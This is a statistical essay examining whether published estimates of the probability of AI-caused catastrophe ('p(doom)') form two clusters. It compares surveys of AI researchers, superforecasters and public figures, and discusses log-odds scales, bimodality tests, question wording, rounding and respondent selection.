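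The blogger plotted answers of exactly 0% at one in a quadrillion, an arbitrary value that puts them in a separate cluster at the far left. Some of these participants may have thought extinction impossible, and others may have rounded down a tiny number. Even excluding the zeros, some superforecasters gave lower estimates than most public sceptics. The philosopher David Thorstad, who doubts that AI poses much existential risk, put the risk at 0.00002% by 2070 when pressed for a number in 2021. That estimate wouldn't have placed Thorstad among the most sceptical tenth of the superforecasters.

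The 29 AI experts' estimates followed a different pattern, with neither one peak nor two on this scale. Two estimates were orders of magnitude away from the rest, and the other 27 were spread roughly evenly from 0.1% to near certainty.

An even spread over orders of magnitude looks quite different in percentages. The range from 0.1% to 100% covers three tenfold steps, from 0.1% to 1%, from 1% to 10%, and from 10% to 100%. If the spread were perfectly even, a third of the experts would be in each. Two-thirds of them would answer below 10%, and a histogram in ordinary percentages would have one tall peak next to zero and a long tail, much like the one for the ESPAI. The median would be the point halfway along the logarithmic scale,

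√(0.1% × 100%) ≈ 3.2%

which is close to the 3% that the AI experts gave. The mean would be

(100% − 0.1%) / ln(1,000) ≈ 14.5%

or more than four times the median. An even spread of this kind would therefore produce roughly the gap in the ESPAI's question with a 100-year limit, where the median was 5% and the mean 14.4%.

The blogger's scale, however, squeezes large probabilities together. Answers of 50% and 99% are only 0.3 of a tenfold step apart, so someone who is undecided appears almost next to someone who is nearly sure of extinction. In log-odds, those answers are 4.6 units apart, as far as 50% is from 1%. The blogger's chart can show that the AI experts' answers were spread widely, but not whether those above 10% were mostly around 20% or included a separate group near 95%.

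Respondents disagreed more about shorter deadlines. For extinction by 2030, the AI experts' estimates ranged over about ten orders of magnitude. For 2100, the 15 general existential-risk experts agreed more closely than any other group and had no outliers, though their estimates still differed by one or two orders of magnitude. Their agreement may partly reflect selection, since people who think an extinction risk is tiny rarely make a career of studying it.

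In ordinary percentages, the combined forecasts of the XPT's superforecasters and domain experts have one peak, near zero. A reader of the summit survey calculated that, excluding the seven people who answered exactly 0%, 95% of the combined group gave 37% or less for extinction through AI by 2100. On the encyclopedia's list, 15 of 37 people are above that level. The XPT's tail is also much thinner than the ESPAI's, partly because its question counted only extinction, while the ESPAI's also counted disempowerment.

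### Newer panels

Several larger projects have asked about AI catastrophes since 2022, but often about much smaller ones. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study with 272 experts, a method in which participants answer in rounds and see how the group responded before answering again. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of leading to catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030, and judged that several would still have at least a 10% chance after practical measures to reduce them.

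Those figures look far higher than anything in the XPT, but both sets of numbers can be reasonable because the studies define catastrophe differently. The Delphi study's threshold was a million deaths or a financial loss of 100 billion dollars, while the XPT's was the death of 10% of humanity, around 800 million people. The Delphi method is also poorly suited to finding clusters, because people who see the group's answer tend to move towards it, and estimates that began with two peaks may finish with one.

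The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a panel that comes closer to repeating the XPT, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year project that surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the ninth wave, which *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers, the Institute asked for the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, both from any source and directly through AI. The XPT's superforecasters gave 2.13% for nearly the same event, and its AI experts gave 12%. Because LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, the Institute can check whether the average changed because everyone's estimate moved a little or because a few people's estimates moved a lot.

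The eighth wave, from April and May 2026, had no question about catastrophe but covered whether and when AGI will arrive, which many estimates of p(doom) depend on. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert put an 80% chance on most panellists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert saw a 25% chance of it happening by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. In the same report, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public.

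These medians allow a rough calculation of how much the deadline alone can change a person's estimate. Someone who shares them would put the chance of AGI by 2039 at about 80% × 25%, or 20%. If they also think AGI has a 50% chance of quickly ending in catastrophe, their p(doom) is 10% for 2039 and half of 80%, or 40%, for 2100. Both answers fall in the middle row of the table of AI researchers and named people. With a 75% chance of catastrophe after AGI, the estimates are 15% for 2039 and 60% for 2100, so the same beliefs could place a person in the middle row or the top group, depending on which year the interviewer mentioned.

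## Does the number of clusters depend on the scale and the test used?

A LessWrong post described the debate over AI and human extinction as highly polarised. Its evidence was a poll with four answer ranges, in which votes peaked in the lowest and the highest. The post argued that if people differed only over details, their answers would follow a normal distribution, which has one peak. It took the two peaks to suggest that people were estimating p(doom) in fundamentally different ways.

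A commenter replied that the poll didn't show two peaks. The lowest range, 0–1%, is narrow in percentages but has no lower limit in log-odds, because a probability can always be closer to 0%. The highest range has no upper limit in log-odds, while the two middle ranges have limits at both ends. If people disagree widely enough, many will fall in the outer ranges even when opinion has a single peak. The commenter thought the votes were consistent with one bell curve in log-odds, with a mean of about −2.5 and a standard deviation of about 5.

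### What that bell curve looks like in percentages

The curve's mean and median are both at log-odds of −2.5, a probability of 1/(1 + e^2.5), or about 8%. An answer of 1%, or log-odds of −4.6, is 0.42 standard deviations below the mean log-odds, so 34% of people are below 1%. By the same method, 8% are above 99%, and only 30% are between 10% and 90%. The mean of their probabilities is about 32%, four times the median.

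In a histogram with bands ten percentage points wide, 52% of these people are in the lowest band, 17% are in the highest, and each of the eight bands in between has 3% to 6%. A poll with four equal ranges would split 61%, 8%, 7% and 24%, which most readers would call polarised. In log-odds, however, the answers have a single peak and become steadily less common on both sides.

The commenter is right that the poll doesn't establish two clusters, but it doesn't establish one either. The four shares add up to 100%, so only three are independent, and choosing the curve's mean and standard deviation uses up two of those. This makes a decent fit easy to get. The curve also has to be very wide, with one standard deviation multiplying the odds by e^5, or about 150. The commenter called this a few bits of evidence, but it is about seven, where each bit doubles the odds.

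### How one peak becomes two

Peaks depend on density, the number of people per unit of the scale, and changing the scale changes the units. Around a probability p, one unit of log-odds covers roughly p(1−p) of probability, which is 25 percentage points near 50% but only one point near 1%. That gives the rule for converting:

density in log-odds = density in p × p(1−p)

Suppose ten people answer between 0.5% and 1.5%, and another ten answer between 45% and 55%. In percentages, the low group is ten times as dense as the middle group, because it spans one point and the middle group spans ten. In log-odds, the low group spans 1.1 units and the middle group 0.4, so the middle group is nearly three times as dense. The main peak of the same twenty answers is therefore near 1% in percentages and near 50% in log-odds.

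Changing the scale doesn't affect which person gave the median answer, the share of people who answered below 1%, or which ranges nobody chose. It can change the number of peaks, and no scale avoids this problem. Plotting people by rank, with each one step from the next, would flatten any set of distinct answers and leave no peaks.

For a bell curve in log-odds, there is an exact condition for a second peak in percentages. Let m be the curve's mean and s² its variance, the square of its standard deviation. Converting the density to percentages means dividing it by p(1−p), and the result is level, at a peak or at the bottom of a dip, wherever

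ln(p/(1−p)) = m + s²(2p − 1)

The left side is a curve that is shallowest at p = 50%, where its slope is 4. The right side is a straight line with a slope of 2s². If s² is 2 or less, the line is never steeper than the curve, so they cross only once and there is one peak. If s² is above 2, they can cross three times, at a peak, a dip and another peak. This happens when

|m| < s²k − 2 artanh(k), where k = √(1 − 2/s²)

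Here artanh(k) is half the natural logarithm of (1+k)/(1−k). For the LessWrong curve, s² is 25 and the right side comes to 20.1, far more than 2.5, so the curve has two peaks when plotted in percentages, with a dip between them at about 55%. The peaks are so close to 0% and 100% (the lower one is at about one in a trillion) that nobody would give them as answers, and a histogram shows them only as tall bands at the two ends.

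As Lad notes in *Two Moments of the Logitnormal Distribution*, Johnson described this family of curves in 1949, but under the uninformative name S_B, so many statisticians don't recognise it. SAS's *The Johnson SB distribution* (2020) plots four members on a scale from 0 to 1. The three with standard deviations of 1.25 or less in log-odds each have one peak, while the fourth, with a standard deviation of 20, is U-shaped.

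Real p(doom) answers are less spread out than the LessWrong curve. If the AI researchers' answers in the 2023 ESPAI followed a bell curve in log-odds, their median of 5% and 95th percentile of 70% would imply a standard deviation of about 2.3. The mean probability under that curve would be about 15.5%, close to the actual mean of 16.2%. The middle half of the summit attendees' answers ranged from 14% to 50%, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.3. For the public figures, the mean and standard deviation below come directly from the 35 values above 0%.

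| Answers | Centre in log-odds | Standard deviation | Two peaks if the centre is within | Peaks in percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong poll, commenter's curve | −2.5 (8%) | 5.0 | ±20.1 | Two |
| Public figures, 35 values | −0.8 (32%) | 2.7 | ±3.8 | Two |
| AI researchers, 2023 | −2.9 (5%) | 2.3 | ±2.1 | One |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | −1.1 (25%) | 1.3 | No value | One |

A single bell curve would therefore give one peak in percentages for both surveys, which matches the actual answers. It would give two peaks for the public figures, so the low and high groups on that list could come from plotting widely spread opinions in percentages. But the two-peak result depends heavily on LeCun and Yampolskiy. Without them, the standard deviation drops from 2.7 to 1.9 and the curve has one peak, though it is close to having two.

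### The public figures in log-odds

The 37 values, each a public statement converted to a single number, can also be grouped into log-odds bands two units wide.

| Log-odds | Probability | People |
|---|---|---|
| Below −4 | Below 1.8% | 4 |
| −4 to −2 | 1.8–11.9% | 9 |
| −2 to 0 | 11.9–50% | 9 |
| 0 to 2 | 50–88.1% | 11 |
| 2 to 4 | 88.1–98.2% | 3 |
| Above 4 | Above 98.2% | 1 |

The counts form one broad hump. The bottom band includes the two people who said 0%. The table puts the five people at exactly 50%, which is a boundary, in the upper band. Moving them to the lower band changes the counts to 4, 9, 14, 6, 3 and 1, which still form one hump but with the peak in a different place.

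Shifting every boundary down by one unit gives counts of 3, 1, 15, 9, 8 and 1. The distribution now has a tall peak between about 5% and 27%, followed by a long shoulder. The three people in the lowest bin are Andreessen and Booch, both at 0%, and LeCun.

The two groups reappear with bands one unit wide. The counts between −3 and 3 are 9, 6, 3, 6, 5 and 3, with a dip in the band from 27% to 50%. Shifting the bands by half a unit nearly removes the dip. The counts from −3.5 to 3.5 are then 5, 9, 4, 5, 4, 4 and 1, which form one peak followed by a plateau.

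The range between 27.5% and 50% is empty on either scale, but it stands out less in log-odds, where it is about one unit wide and the gap between LeCun's estimate and the next lowest is 4.6 units. Eight people's estimates lie right at its edges, and five of those eight are midpoints of wide ranges. The list does have a high group, but whether a dip separates it from the lower estimates depends on choices about bands and midpoints that don't reflect anyone's beliefs.

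### Which scale is better

Percentages are the natural scale for decisions. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of L, someone who gives it probability p expects to lose p × L, so moving from 1% to 2% adds as much to the expected loss as moving from 50% to 51%. A precaution that removed the risk entirely and cost a hundredth of L would be worth taking for anyone above 1%, which is 33 of the 37 people. If it cost half of L, it would be worth taking only for the ten people above 50%. The difference between LeCun's 0.01% and Andreessen's 0% is too small to see on a percentage scale and would matter for hardly any decision.

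Log-odds are better for measuring how far apart people are in their reasoning. To move LeCun to Hubinger's 10%, evidence would have to be about 1,100 times more likely if a catastrophe were coming than if it weren't. To move someone from 10% to Tegmark's 90%, it would have to be only 81 times more likely. By this measure LeCun is further from Hubinger than Tegmark is, whereas on a percentage scale LeCun is much closer.

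We might also expect a bell curve in log-odds because a person who weighs many separate pieces of evidence adds up their effects in log-odds, and sums of many small independent effects tend towards a bell curve. This argument is weaker for p(doom) because a few big questions, such as whether AGI is possible soon, may matter much more than the rest. Also, someone who multiplies the chances of several steps is adding logarithms of probabilities, not log-odds, which gives a different shape when the probabilities are high.

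The weakness of log-odds is that they magnify differences between tiny probabilities, and few people have thought hard about whether their estimate is 0.01% or 0.0001%. LeCun's 0.01%, for example, is a conversion of his remark about an asteroid. Converting the same remark to 0.0001% would have moved his estimate 4.6 units to the left, as far as from 50% to 1%.

The LessWrong post is about whether people reason in different ways, and log-odds seem better than percentages for that question, at least between about 1% and 99%. A second peak that appears only in percentages is poor evidence of two ways of thinking. It would be much stronger evidence if it appeared on both scales and with several sets of bands.

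### Two groups can make one peak

Conversely, a single peak doesn't prove that there is only one group. *Is Human Height Bimodal?* (Schilling, Watkins and Watkins, 2002) used American survey data to show that the combined heights of men and women in their twenties have only one peak, although they are a favourite classroom example of a distribution with two. Men averaged 69.3 inches and women 64.1, but this difference of 5.2 inches is too small, relative to the spread within each sex, to produce two peaks.

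Two bell curves of equal size and equal standard deviation add up to a curve with two peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart, a rule that goes back to a 1904 result by Helguero. A bell curve is dome-shaped within one standard deviation of its centre and bends upwards further out. If the centres are less than two standard deviations apart, the point halfway between them is under both domes, so the sum peaks there. If they are further apart, both curves bend upwards at the midpoint, so the sum dips there.

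When the centres of two equal-sized groups are just over two standard deviations apart, the dip between them is too slight to notice. A dip of 36%, as in a famous photograph of students lined up by height, needs a separation of about three standard deviations. Groups of unequal size must be further apart than equal ones to form two peaks at all. If one group holds 30% of the people and the other 70%, with equal standard deviations, the centres must be about 2.7 standard deviations apart.

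For example, suppose p(doom) estimates, measured in log-odds, come from two camps, each with a standard deviation of 1.5, slightly more than that of the summit attendees as a whole. If 70% of people belong to a low camp centred on 10%, the high camp would have to be centred above about 87% for a second peak to appear. A high camp centred on 60% would reflect a real difference of opinion but would show up only as a thicker tail.

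### Three ways to test for a second peak

Looking at histograms leaves a lot to the eye, so statisticians have developed formal tests.

Hartigan and Hartigan's 1985 dip test plots the answers from lowest to highest as a staircase that rises one step at each answer. Its height at any point is the share of people who answered that much or less. For a distribution with one peak, the equivalent line gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. The test finds the line of this shape that fits the staircase best, and the dip is the largest vertical gap between the two. Two tight, distant groups of equal size produce a dip of about 0.25, the largest possible.

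Chance alone produces some dip. *Macros to Conduct Tests of Multimodality in SAS* (2018) describes the usual way to account for this, which is to draw many random samples from a flat distribution and see how often their dips are at least as large as the observed one. A flat distribution gives larger dips than most distributions with a clear peak, so the test rarely detects a false second peak but often misses a real one.

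Silverman's test, from 1981, places a small bell curve on each answer and adds the curves together. If the curves are narrow, the total has many peaks, which merge as the curves widen. The critical bandwidth is the smallest width at which only one peak is left. Two distant groups of answers need a lot of smoothing to merge, so a large critical bandwidth points to two peaks. To judge whether it is large enough to reject a single peak, the tester draws new samples from the smoothed one-peak curve and finds the critical bandwidth of each. If few of them need as much smoothing as the real answers did, the tester rejects the idea of a single peak.

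Without a statistical test, the number of clusters found can depend heavily on how much the data are smoothed. Ameijeiras-Alonso, Crujeiras and Rodríguez-Casal (2016), in *Mode testing, critical bandwidth and excess mass*, plotted the thickness of 485 Mexican stamps from 1872. The plot had four peaks at one smoothing width and seven at about half that width.

A third approach finds the single bell curve that makes the answers most probable, then the best combination of two bell curves, and compares them. Two curves always fit at least as well as one, because they have five adjustable numbers (two means, two standard deviations and a weight) where one curve has two, so the comparison includes a penalty for the extra three. Under the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a common choice, the penalty grows with the number of answers. With 37 answers, two curves score better only if they make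 the data more than 225 times as probable as one curve does. The Akaike information criterion (AIC), which has a lighter penalty, requires a factor of about 20.

This method counts bell curves, not peaks. A skewed distribution with one peak and a long tail can easily need two bell curves, a narrow one for the peak and a wide one for the tail. The ESPAI answers have that shape when expressed in percentages, so a result of two curves would not be evidence of two camps. *Exploring polymorphisms in B-DNA helical conformations*, a study of the shapes DNA can take, uses BIC to count the curves and then a version of Helguerro's theorem to check whether they are far enough apart to make two peaks.

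All of these methods depend on the scale. The dip test checks whether a line steepens and then flattens, and stretching the axis can remove that shape. Silverman's small curves all have the same width, but a width of five percentage points is about 0.2 units of log-odds at 50% and several units at 1%. Fitting bell curves in percentages tests a different theory from fitting them in log-odds.

Silverman's test has an extra problem with log-odds. Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues explain that on a scale with no ends, the most extreme answers generally determine the critical bandwidth, regardless of the peaks. Among the public figures, the test would mostly measure how far LeCun and Yampolskiy are from everyone else. Hall and York's 2001 version avoids this by counting peaks only inside a chosen interval, such as 1% to 99%, but then the result depends partly on the interval.

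### Round numbers and small samples

These tests assume that answers can take any value, but people giving a p(doom) prefer round numbers. With little smoothing, each group of identical answers, such as the five public figures at 50%, forms its own peak. A test may then correctly reject a single peak because the answers bunch at round numbers, even if opinion is not divided.

Schilling and colleagues found the same problem with heights. When 77 male students at the University of California, Davis, wrote down their own heights, the answers had a spike at six feet that chance could not reasonably explain, apparently because men an inch or two shorter had rounded up. Software handles repeated answers only crudely. For some of its tests, *Multimode* (2018), a package for the statistical language R, shifts the data slightly when values repeat. Five answers of 50% would still be almost as tightly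 bunched after the shift.

Small samples are lumpy even without rounding. In 1964 Murphy drew twelve samples of 50 from a single bell curve and plotted them, and Schilling and colleagues judged that about eight could reasonably pass for bimodal. A 1914 photograph of 175 students lined up by height also shows two peaks, although all of them were men. Schilling and colleagues concluded from simulations that two groups usually show up clearly if each has at least 25 people and they are about three standard deviations apart. The public list has ten people at 70% or above, the XPT had 29 AI experts, and the summit survey had 59 respondents in all.

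Formal tests don't make up for samples this small. Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues ran several tests on simulated samples of 50, 200 and 1,000 from 25 known distributions, with each test set to wrongly reject a single peak 10% of the time. At a sample size of 50, on three of the one-peaked distributions, Silverman's test never rejected a single peak and the dip test rejected it less than 3% of the time. Tests that reject so rarely will also miss many real second peaks, so a result of "one peak" from 37 answers would tell us very little. Their own test, which combines smoothing with a measure related to the dip, came much closer to the intended error rate.

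Larger samples can mislead too if the groups are close together. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *critband*, a paper on software for finding peaks, generated data from pairs of equal bell curves. Two of their samples had 600 points each and came from curves with centres 2.5 standard deviations apart, so the true distribution had two shallow peaks. One sample gave a p-value of 0.251, so a one-peaked distribution would produce results at least this extreme about a quarter of the time. The other gave 0.055. Neither is below the usual threshold of 0.05, and the p-values differ only by chance, since the two distributions have the same shape. BIC selected two bell curves in both cases. With groups eight standard deviations apart, 60 points were enough for the test to detect two peaks easily.

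No published study appears to have run any of these tests on p(doom) answers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a related survey of AI experts, but it was designed to find out what drives their disagreement. Claims that p(doom) is or isn't bimodal have so far rested on charts, polls and summary figures.

The data for a proper test are public. They include 1,321 answers to the general ESPAI question, enough to detect a second peak of moderate size, and the individual XPT forecasts. Anyone who runs the test will have to decide how to handle answers of 0%, and whether to treat an answer of 10% as exactly 10% or as anything from about 7% to 15%.

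## How much of the pattern comes from wording, rounding and who answers?

A test for two peaks can only use the figures people gave. Those figures depend on how the question was worded, how people round, how far they defer to each other and who agreed to answer, and any of these can create or hide a cluster.

Log-odds give a common scale for comparing such different effects. On the encyclopedia's list of named people, the median is 10% for the 22 people in the low group and 85% for the ten in the high group, a gap of 3.9 units of log-odds. An effect of about that size could move someone from one group to the other without any change of opinion.

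### Four versions of one question

In 2023 AI Impacts asked researchers about extinction-level outcomes in four ways, through the five-outcome question and three direct ones.

| What the question asked about | People | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcomes, as one of five | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances causing extinction or severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
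| Human inability to control AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from losing control can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances of any kind. Yet the question about control got higher answers. Naming a cause may make the outcome easier to picture, although the gap between 47% and 51% is small enough to be chance. The 100-year limit lowered the answers, as it should.

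A shift of four people in a hundred was enough to double the median from 5% to 10%. Hardly anyone answers between those two numbers, so the median jumps from one to the other once more than half the group answers 10% or more. Even at face value, the jump is only 0.75 units of log-odds, about a fifth of the distance between the two public groups.

The means differed more, at 9% for the five-outcome question and 16.2% for the general one, although nearly everyone who answered the general question had also answered the other. Part of the gap may come from how people with no idea respond to each format. They can type 50 into an empty box, but if they split 100% evenly among five outcomes, the worst one gets only 20%.

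Wording had larger effects elsewhere in the same survey. Grace and colleagues asked some people how likely human-level AI was by certain years, and asked others in what year the chance would reach certain levels. The first group gave a 50% chance at 34 years, and the second at 17. Asking about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks moved the 50% date from 2047 to 2116. Anyone who gives a p(doom) with a deadline first has to guess when such AI will arrive, so part of the spread in those figures may come from how people frame that question to themselves.

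Asking researchers for their main worry, rather than a probability, can make existential risk almost disappear from the answers. Researchers at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers, "What worries you most about AI?" About 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation, according to Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* This doesn't conflict with the ESPAI, because a person's main worry is weak evidence of the probability they would give to a remote risk. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance can still worry most about disinformation, which is already here.

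### Percentages or odds

The largest wording effect on record comes from the XPT's survey of the public. When the organisers asked for the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When they asked for it as "1 in X", after giving examples of rare events such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, the median was about 1 in 30 million.

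In log-odds, that is a drop of 14 units, more than three times the distance between the low and high public groups. It covers most of the range from LeCun's estimate to Yampolskiy's. If experts responded the same way, the low cluster would be partly a result of asking for percentages, which draws people towards whole numbers between 1 and 99.

Nobody has shown that the effect applies to forecasters or AI researchers. The people in the experiment were college graduates. The organisers also changed two things at once, the examples and the use of odds, and readers of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* disagreed about which one mattered. One thought the examples would lower answers more than the odds would. Another expected the drop to persist with hardly any examples, because people mostly encounter odds when they hear about lotteries and other unlikely events.

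AI Impacts has given several reasons to doubt that its respondents' 5% stands for a tiny probability. Someone who believed the chance was 0.0001% and felt obliged to enter a whole number would pick 0 or 1, not 5. Many people also answered 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if those answers stood for tiny probabilities too. Researchers who have thought a lot about the subject have presumably come across other rare events, but they give slightly higher figures than the rest, with a median of 9% against 5%. AI Impacts accepts that many answers of 0% and 1% may stand for tiny fractions of a percent.

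These arguments are convincing for the middle of the distribution but leave the bottom uncertain. Correcting an answer from 1% to 0.001% would barely change the median or mean, but it would move that person 6.9 units to the left in log-odds. If enough people needed this correction, a separate low cluster would appear where there had been only a tail.

### One opinion, several events

Christiano's 2023 figures can be taken apart to see how much the choice of event matters. His 22% for an AI takeover was made up of 15% for a takeover by AI that humans build and 7% for a later takeover by AI that those systems build in turn. To this he added 9% for most people dying for other reasons, such as a more destructive war, as *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* sets out. Other ways of permanently spoiling the future make up the rest of his total:

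22% + 9% + 15% = 46%

If we include both of his figures for most people dying, his "p(doom)" on that one day was 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on the definition. The lowest and highest differ by 1.9 units of log-odds, about half the distance between the two public groups.

Differences in definition of that size would widen the distribution without splitting it into two peaks, at least if Christiano's range is typical. Suppose everyone held roughly Christiano's views, half of them answered for the narrowest event and half for the widest, and each half had a standard deviation of 1.3 units, like the safety leaders surveyed in 2026. The two centres would be about 1.5 standard deviations apart. Equal groups must be more than two standard deviations apart before a dip appears between them, so the result would be one wide peak.

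Part of the gap between high and low estimates may come from which outcomes they cover. A reader of his post gave a 60% chance of doom and a 10% chance of extinction by 2050. The reader compared this with Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who had given about 12% for doom and at least 9% for extinction by 2050. The two fall into different groups on doom but nearly agree on extinction by 2050. Low estimates also depend on which outcomes are counted. *Against “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, a reply to Yudkowsky's book, gives 2.6% for misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone, and about 8% for people using AI to that end in other ways. Counting both would roughly quadruple the figure.

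The conditions attached to an estimate can matter more than the event being estimated. In replies under the same post, Christiano said that if nobody made any effort to avoid a takeover, his 15% estimate for takeover by AI built by humans would rise to about 50%. If that neglect continued indefinitely, and nothing else went wrong first, he thought takeover might be 80–90% likely. Going from 15% to that range is a shift of 3 to 4 units, enough to move him from the low group to the high one. He added that it is hard to say what "no effort" would mean. Another participant put the chance of a very bad outcome at 95% or more if the efforts people do make prove inadequate, but hesitated to give an overall figure. Comparing one person's conditional figure with another's unconditional one would therefore exaggerate how far apart they are.

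### Round numbers and fifty-fifty

People asked for a probability tend to give round numbers, a pattern called heaping. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) reports an experiment in which about 55% of answers on a 100-point scale were multiples of five, compared with the roughly 20% expected if answers were spread evenly over the whole numbers. Of the 16 public p(doom) estimates given as single numbers on the encyclopedia's list, 15 are multiples of five. The exception is Buterin's 12%, and Christiano's 46% would be a second if the editors hadn't rounded it up to 50%.

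Rounding can create dips in a smooth distribution. The bell curve in log-odds that matches the researchers' median and upper tail in 2023 puts about 6% of people between 40% and 60%, with no visible peak there. If all of them say 50%, everyone between 25% and 40% says 30%, and everyone between 60% and 75% says 70%, the ten-point bands from 30% to 80% hold 8%, 0%, 6%, 0% and 3% of people. Rounding has then produced a clear peak at 50% that the underlying opinions don't have. The public list also has five people at 50% and empty bands on either side.

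Answers of 50% have a further problem, because many people who give them aren't estimating anything. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, looked at surveys that asked about fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, and noticed a seemingly out-of-place "blip" at 50. In two studies, the blip vanished when they used explicit response options instead of an open-ended scale. Their explanation was that the open-ended format leads some people to write 50 to mean "fifty-fifty", in the sense of having no idea.

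*Fooling Yourself* (2026) describes an experiment in which people received clues that carried no information. Some of them revised their estimates to exactly 50%, even when their earlier estimates were far from it. Earlier work had found that people who are unsure what probability to give report figures closer to 50%. That would explain a drift towards the middle, but not why people chose exactly 50%. The experimenters didn't measure how unsure people were, so the cause remains open.

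The same habit may appear in p(doom) estimates, since Geoffrey Irving's 50% reflects his personal uncertainty, according to the encyclopedia's note. The ESPAI's direct questions used the open-ended format that produces the blip. If one respondent in ten had typed 50 to mean "no idea", those answers would account for 5 of the 16.2 points in the mean, and everyone else's mean would be 12.4%. The median would still be 5%.

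Some people who answer 50% mean it, so it would be wrong to delete every 50%. To identify those who don't, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people for their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and then whether each answer was a good estimate or whether they didn't know the chances. The same follow-up could easily be added to a p(doom) survey. But the fifty-fifty habit can only account for a cluster in the middle, not for ten named people at 70% or above.

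### Hinton's two figures

A person who gives a p(doom) may be reporting their own reading of the arguments or a figure that also takes other people's views into account. Hinton has given both, more than 50% for the first and 10–20% for the second, so whoever quotes him can choose which to use. The encyclopedia lists both, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), which cites the encyclopedia's list, puts Hinton at 50%.

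The two figures allow a rough estimate of how much he defers. I assume his own view is 50%, use the low range's midpoint of 15%, and represent everyone else by the researchers' median of 5%. Averaging in log-odds, he then gives his own view about 40% of the weight. If everyone on the public list deferred to the same 5% in the same proportion, the list's standard deviation would shrink from 2.7 units to about 1.1. A bell curve in log-odds has a single peak in percentages when its standard deviation is below 1.4, so general deference could merge the list's two groups.

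That assumes everyone defers to the same consensus. People may well defer mostly to colleagues and friends, in which case each circle would converge on its own figure and the gap between circles would be easier to see. If only some people defer, the others' estimates remain in the tails. Few of those on the list have said which kind of figure they gave, so the size and even the direction of the effect are unknown. Surveys could measure it by asking for both kinds.

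### People who won't give a number

LeCun's entry on the list is based on his remark about an asteroid, because he refused to give an exact number. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of deep learning, has called extinction "pretty unlikely" and an AI-caused catastrophe on the scale of COVID "fairly high", also without giving numbers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, object to making such estimates at all, arguing that they are so uncertain, and have so little empirical evidence behind them, that acting on them would be a mistake.

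Translating such remarks into numbers is risky. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* describes how, in 1951, US intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a founder of the profession, asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they'd had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% (1 to 4) to 80% (4 to 1). That range spans 2.8 units of log-odds, about 70% of the distance between the low and high p(doom) groups.

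Leaving these people out also distorts the list, because those who refuse to give a number are mostly sceptics. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible has little reason to work out whether it is 0.1% or 0.001%, and someone who rejects such forecasts on principle won't give one. If ten sceptics at 0.1% joined the 37 people on the list, the mean would fall from 36% to 29% and the median from 20% to 12%, though the high group would stay the same size. On a percentage scale the low peak would grow, and on a log-odds scale the ten would form a separate cluster far below nearly everyone else. The list may therefore understate how divided opinion is.

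### An audience at Harvard

The Harvard event of March 2026 shows how much the figures can depend on who answers. About 180 people came to hear Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, speak about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Soares and the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin, who moderated, covers the 89 people who completed a survey both before and after. Their mean estimate beforehand was 50.5%, compared with the researchers' 16.2%.

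The best evidence that selection matters comes from another item in the survey, which Kestin and Soares copied word for word from a well-known public statement. It says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 national poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The dates differ, but two years of AI progress can hardly explain the whole gap between the audience and the students.

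Kestin and Soares changed the researchers' probability question in two ways. They told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", a condition that, judging by Christiano's replies, can raise an estimate a great deal. They also replaced the open answer box with seven ranges and labelled the middle one, 40–60%, "roughly a coin flip". For the analysis they converted each range to its midpoint. The average of the seven midpoints is exactly 50%, so people ticking ranges at random would have produced nearly the same mean as the audience did. The mean therefore doesn't show whether the audience was confident or bewildered, though the similarity isn't evidence that anyone answered at random. The label on the middle range also gave people with no idea an obvious answer to choose.

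After the talk the mean rose to 56.9%, with 29 people raising their estimates, 6 lowering them and 54 keeping them the same. Newcomers moved most, with nine of the 15 people who had heard little about the subject raising their estimates and none lowering them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The hour-long talk by one speaker raised the mean by about six points, which is small compared with the difference between this audience and the AI researchers.

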